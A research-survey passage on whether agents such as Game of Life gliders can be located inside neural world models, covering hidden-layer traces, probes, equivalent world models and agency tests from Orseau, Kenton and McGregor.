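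A stricter check is also easy, because a one-step network's prediction for a cell depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours, so a researcher can try all 512 cases. If the network gets one case wrong and its outputs are rounded to 0 or 1, it makes the same mistake every time, which makes it an exact cellular automaton with a slightly different rule. A lone glider moving in one direction involves only 46 of the 512 cases in its four-step cycle, counting the empty neighbourhood. An error in any of the other 466 leaves the glider intact, so a detector could find perfect gliders in a world whose rule is wrong.

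Without rounding, small errors can blur a glider's edge. In the hand-set network, a dead cell with three neighbours at 0.9 instead of 1 still becomes live, with a value of 0.9997. If the three neighbours are at 0.8, the cell's value is only 0.018 and the birth fails. This network therefore repairs slight blurring, but worse blurring destroys the glider. A learned network may have a less sharp threshold, so half-live cells could persist, and a definition that needs a border of dead cells, like Gaul's, would then not clearly apply.

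### The trace of a glider in the hidden layer

The grids below show a glider and the values of A and B for the same cells, with dots for dead cells and zeros.

```
glider       A                       B
.....        .   .   .    .    .     .  .  .  .  .
..#..        .   .   .    .    .     .  .  .  .  .
...#.        .   .   2    0.1  .     .  1  3  2  .
.###.        .   .   0.1  .    .     .  .  2  1  .
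.....        .   .   .    .    .     .  .  1  .  .
```

Only six of the 22 cells that Beer assigns to the glider have a hidden value above zero. The two live cells that are about to die have hidden values of zero at their positions, and a live cell alone on the grid would produce only zeros. A detector that treated hidden zeros as empty space would therefore detect a smaller object in a slightly different place.

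The hidden values also depend on arbitrary features of the weights. Doubling A and B and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them leaves every prediction the same. This rescaling does not change mutual information, but a threshold on the size of hidden values would pick out different cells. Ahmed and Davis found that their successful networks had more varied weights than those of other designs, so their 128 networks would allow a direct test of whether a detector finds the same gliders in different networks that make the same predictions.

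No hidden value in a one-step network can represent a glider, because each hidden value depends on only nine cells. The network doesn't need to represent gliders either, since the rule predicts every cell without them. Gliders would be more useful to a network that predicts four steps at once, because it could move the whole shape one cell diagonally. Training seldom produces networks that predict that far ahead.

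Springer and Kenyon did not look for gliders in their networks. A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that applies an individuality measure from artificial life to a trained world model or uses another method to locate agents in one.

The closest work uses probes, small classifiers trained to read a known fact from a network's hidden values. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) lists several cases, including a network trained on the board game Othello whose hidden values contained the state of the board. It also applies probes to current world models to test whether they contain reliable physical information. Probes need labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for.

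A probe can also compute some of the structure it appears to find. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that when a probe is trained with labels, it can be unclear whether the structure lies in the network, the probe or both together. In the Game of Life network, it would clearly lie in the probe. A probe that detects a glider from a five-by-five block of hidden values has to combine the cells itself, because the network never does.

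Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a stricter standard. The network's computation must pass through a simplified state of the world, and that state must not follow trivially from the data or the task. Finding the next grid in C fails the second condition, because the task is to output the next grid. An untrained network would be a useful control for gliders, because its hidden values still depend on the input, and a detector might find gliders there that training did not produce.

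### Different models of the same world

Two world models can both be perfect and still contain different objects. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies world models for testing AI agents before deployment. Many models with different hidden states generate the same interface, meaning the same probabilities of everything an agent could observe for each sequence of actions it could take. The agent cannot tell these models apart, but a detector that works on hidden states might find a creature in one of them and nothing in another.

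They recommend choosing among these models by purpose, because no single one has every desirable property. An efficient model leaves out whatever makes no difference to the agent under test, such as regions that a robot can never reach. It would therefore also leave out another creature that never affects what the robot observes, so a detector could find only agents that matter to the one the model was built for.

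Reducing the number of states in a model can also remove the probabilities that most measures need. Merging states that behave identically leaves some redundancy if one state's predictions are a weighted combination of other states' predictions. Suppose state D's predictions equal A's plus B's minus C's. Removing D then requires a weight of −1, which is not a probability. Rosas and colleagues show that a model that allows such weights can always reach the smallest possible number of states, but nobody can sample sequences of its hidden states. Entropy and mutual information are undefined for those states, although the predicted observations still have ordinary probabilities.

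Another of their constructions might give a detector a standard form to work on. It groups all histories of actions and observations that lead to the same predictions, just as local causal states group the light cones of a single cell. This gives the smallest model whose state holds only information from the past, and any other model of that type reduces to it once equivalent states are merged. Using it would remove differences that come only from a particular training run. But it assigns one state to the whole world, without dividing that state by location, so a researcher would have to reconstruct which part of it belongs to a glider.

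### Agent or device

Finding an entity would leave the question of whether it is an agent. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, answer it by comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device reacts to its inputs according to a table, whereas an agent chooses the actions that best serve a goal. If D is the average probability of the observed actions over all the devices considered, and G is the same average over the agents, then with equal prior odds

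```
probability of an agent = G / (D + G)
```

They tested this on a triangle that moves in four directions on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move depends on what is in front of it and on its last move, which gives 24 situations and about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible tables of moves. An agent tries to reach one of the balloons and sometimes makes a wrong move. In the results table, a lower score means a better explanation, and each point corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

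| Path of the triangle | Device score (−ln D) | Agent score (−ln G) | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

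The fifth row uses a version that lets the goal change. With a fixed goal, the agent score is 92.1 and the device explanation scores better.

The method assumes a clearly identified system with known inputs and outputs, which a detector would have to provide. Its results also depend heavily on which devices and goals are on the list. Suppose a glider crosses an empty grid, each four-step cycle counts as one move in one of four diagonal directions, and the four corners are the possible goals. After 20 moves towards the same corner, the formulas from the experiment give D = 0.0006 and G = 0.012, which means a 95 percent probability that the glider is an agent. This happens because the corner is already on the list of goals, while the device tables start with no preference for going straight. Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version that weights every possible program by its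 length. It should treat "keep going" as simple, but nobody can compute it exactly.

### Changing the consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a test based only on what a system does will mistake accidental success for agency. The glider illustrates this, as does the paper's example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently.

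The main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips to the opposite side 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so choosing right finds it 70 percent of the time and choosing left 30 percent. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will switch. A rock would not adapt to a wider pipe, and a glider would not turn round if the rule changed so that its heading led away from the corner.

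To turn this into a procedure, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how that variable depends on its causes. An experimenter changes one variable, leaves a second free to vary, holds the rest fixed, and records whether the second responds. Two further tests identify decisions and goals.

- If the mouse's habits still respond to where the cheese tends to be after the experimenter has cut off everything that finding the cheese leads to, the mouse values the cheese for its own sake.
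- If the habits stop responding once the mouse's choice no longer affects anything, the choice is a decision.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right agents under five assumptions, and say it may suit software simulations, where experiments are easy to run. They worked through their examples on paper. When two agents share one goal, as in a model of a robot that helps a person, the procedure merges them into a single agent.

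Several requirements of Kenton and colleagues' procedure would be hard to meet in a world model. The researcher must choose the variables in advance, and Kenton and colleagues note that how detailed these are may affect whether the procedure finds agents. The theorem also assumes that an experimenter can make a variable depend on its causes in any way. A cell in the Game of Life has nine causes, so it could follow any of 2⁵¹² rules. The agent must also be able to learn about the experimenter's changes. Kenton and colleagues do not count a trained policy with frozen weights as an agent, though they count the training process that produced it.

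Agents that a model has learned to imitate are also harder to test. Suppose a model learned from recordings of mice on one kind of ice. Its simulated mouse may habitually turn right, and keep turning right when the experimenter changes the ice. That would show only that the model had not learned how mice adapt, which reflects the training data as much as the mouse. Recordings of mice on many kinds of ice would make the test fairer.

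### Some goal always fits

*Discovering Agents* relies on interventions because behaviour alone is a weak guide, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system by its responses to every possible sequence of inputs, and a simulation could in principle supply these responses. They then look for an imagined environment, with an event that counts as success, in which this behaviour gives the best chance of succeeding at least once. Such an environment represents the beliefs and goal that an observer attributes to the system.

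Every system has at least one interpretation as pursuing a goal, though it may be trivial. A system's behaviour is the only optimal way to pursue some goal if and only if the system is deterministic. The proof uses an imagined environment in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently ruins its chances of success. A glider in a deterministic world therefore has a goal that explains everything it does, which is to behave exactly as that glider does.

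McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for tests that infer agency from behaviour, and describe it as a challenge to approaches like that of Orseau and colleagues. The test of agents against devices avoids this problem only by restricting or weighting the goals. The theorem also matters for Biehl's work, which still lacks a definition of goals. His working definition of an agent allows any goal, so requiring a goal excludes nothing by itself. McGregor and colleagues have no measure of which interpretations are better, but they suspect that the answer lies in bounded rationality, where a system does the best it can with limited memory or computation.

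*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also uses the system's internal dynamics. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world. Given a POMDP, the method checks whether the system's internal states can consistently stand for beliefs about the hidden state, and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. Researchers can record a world model's hidden values at every step, so they could get these dynamics from it once a detector had established which values belong to the entity.
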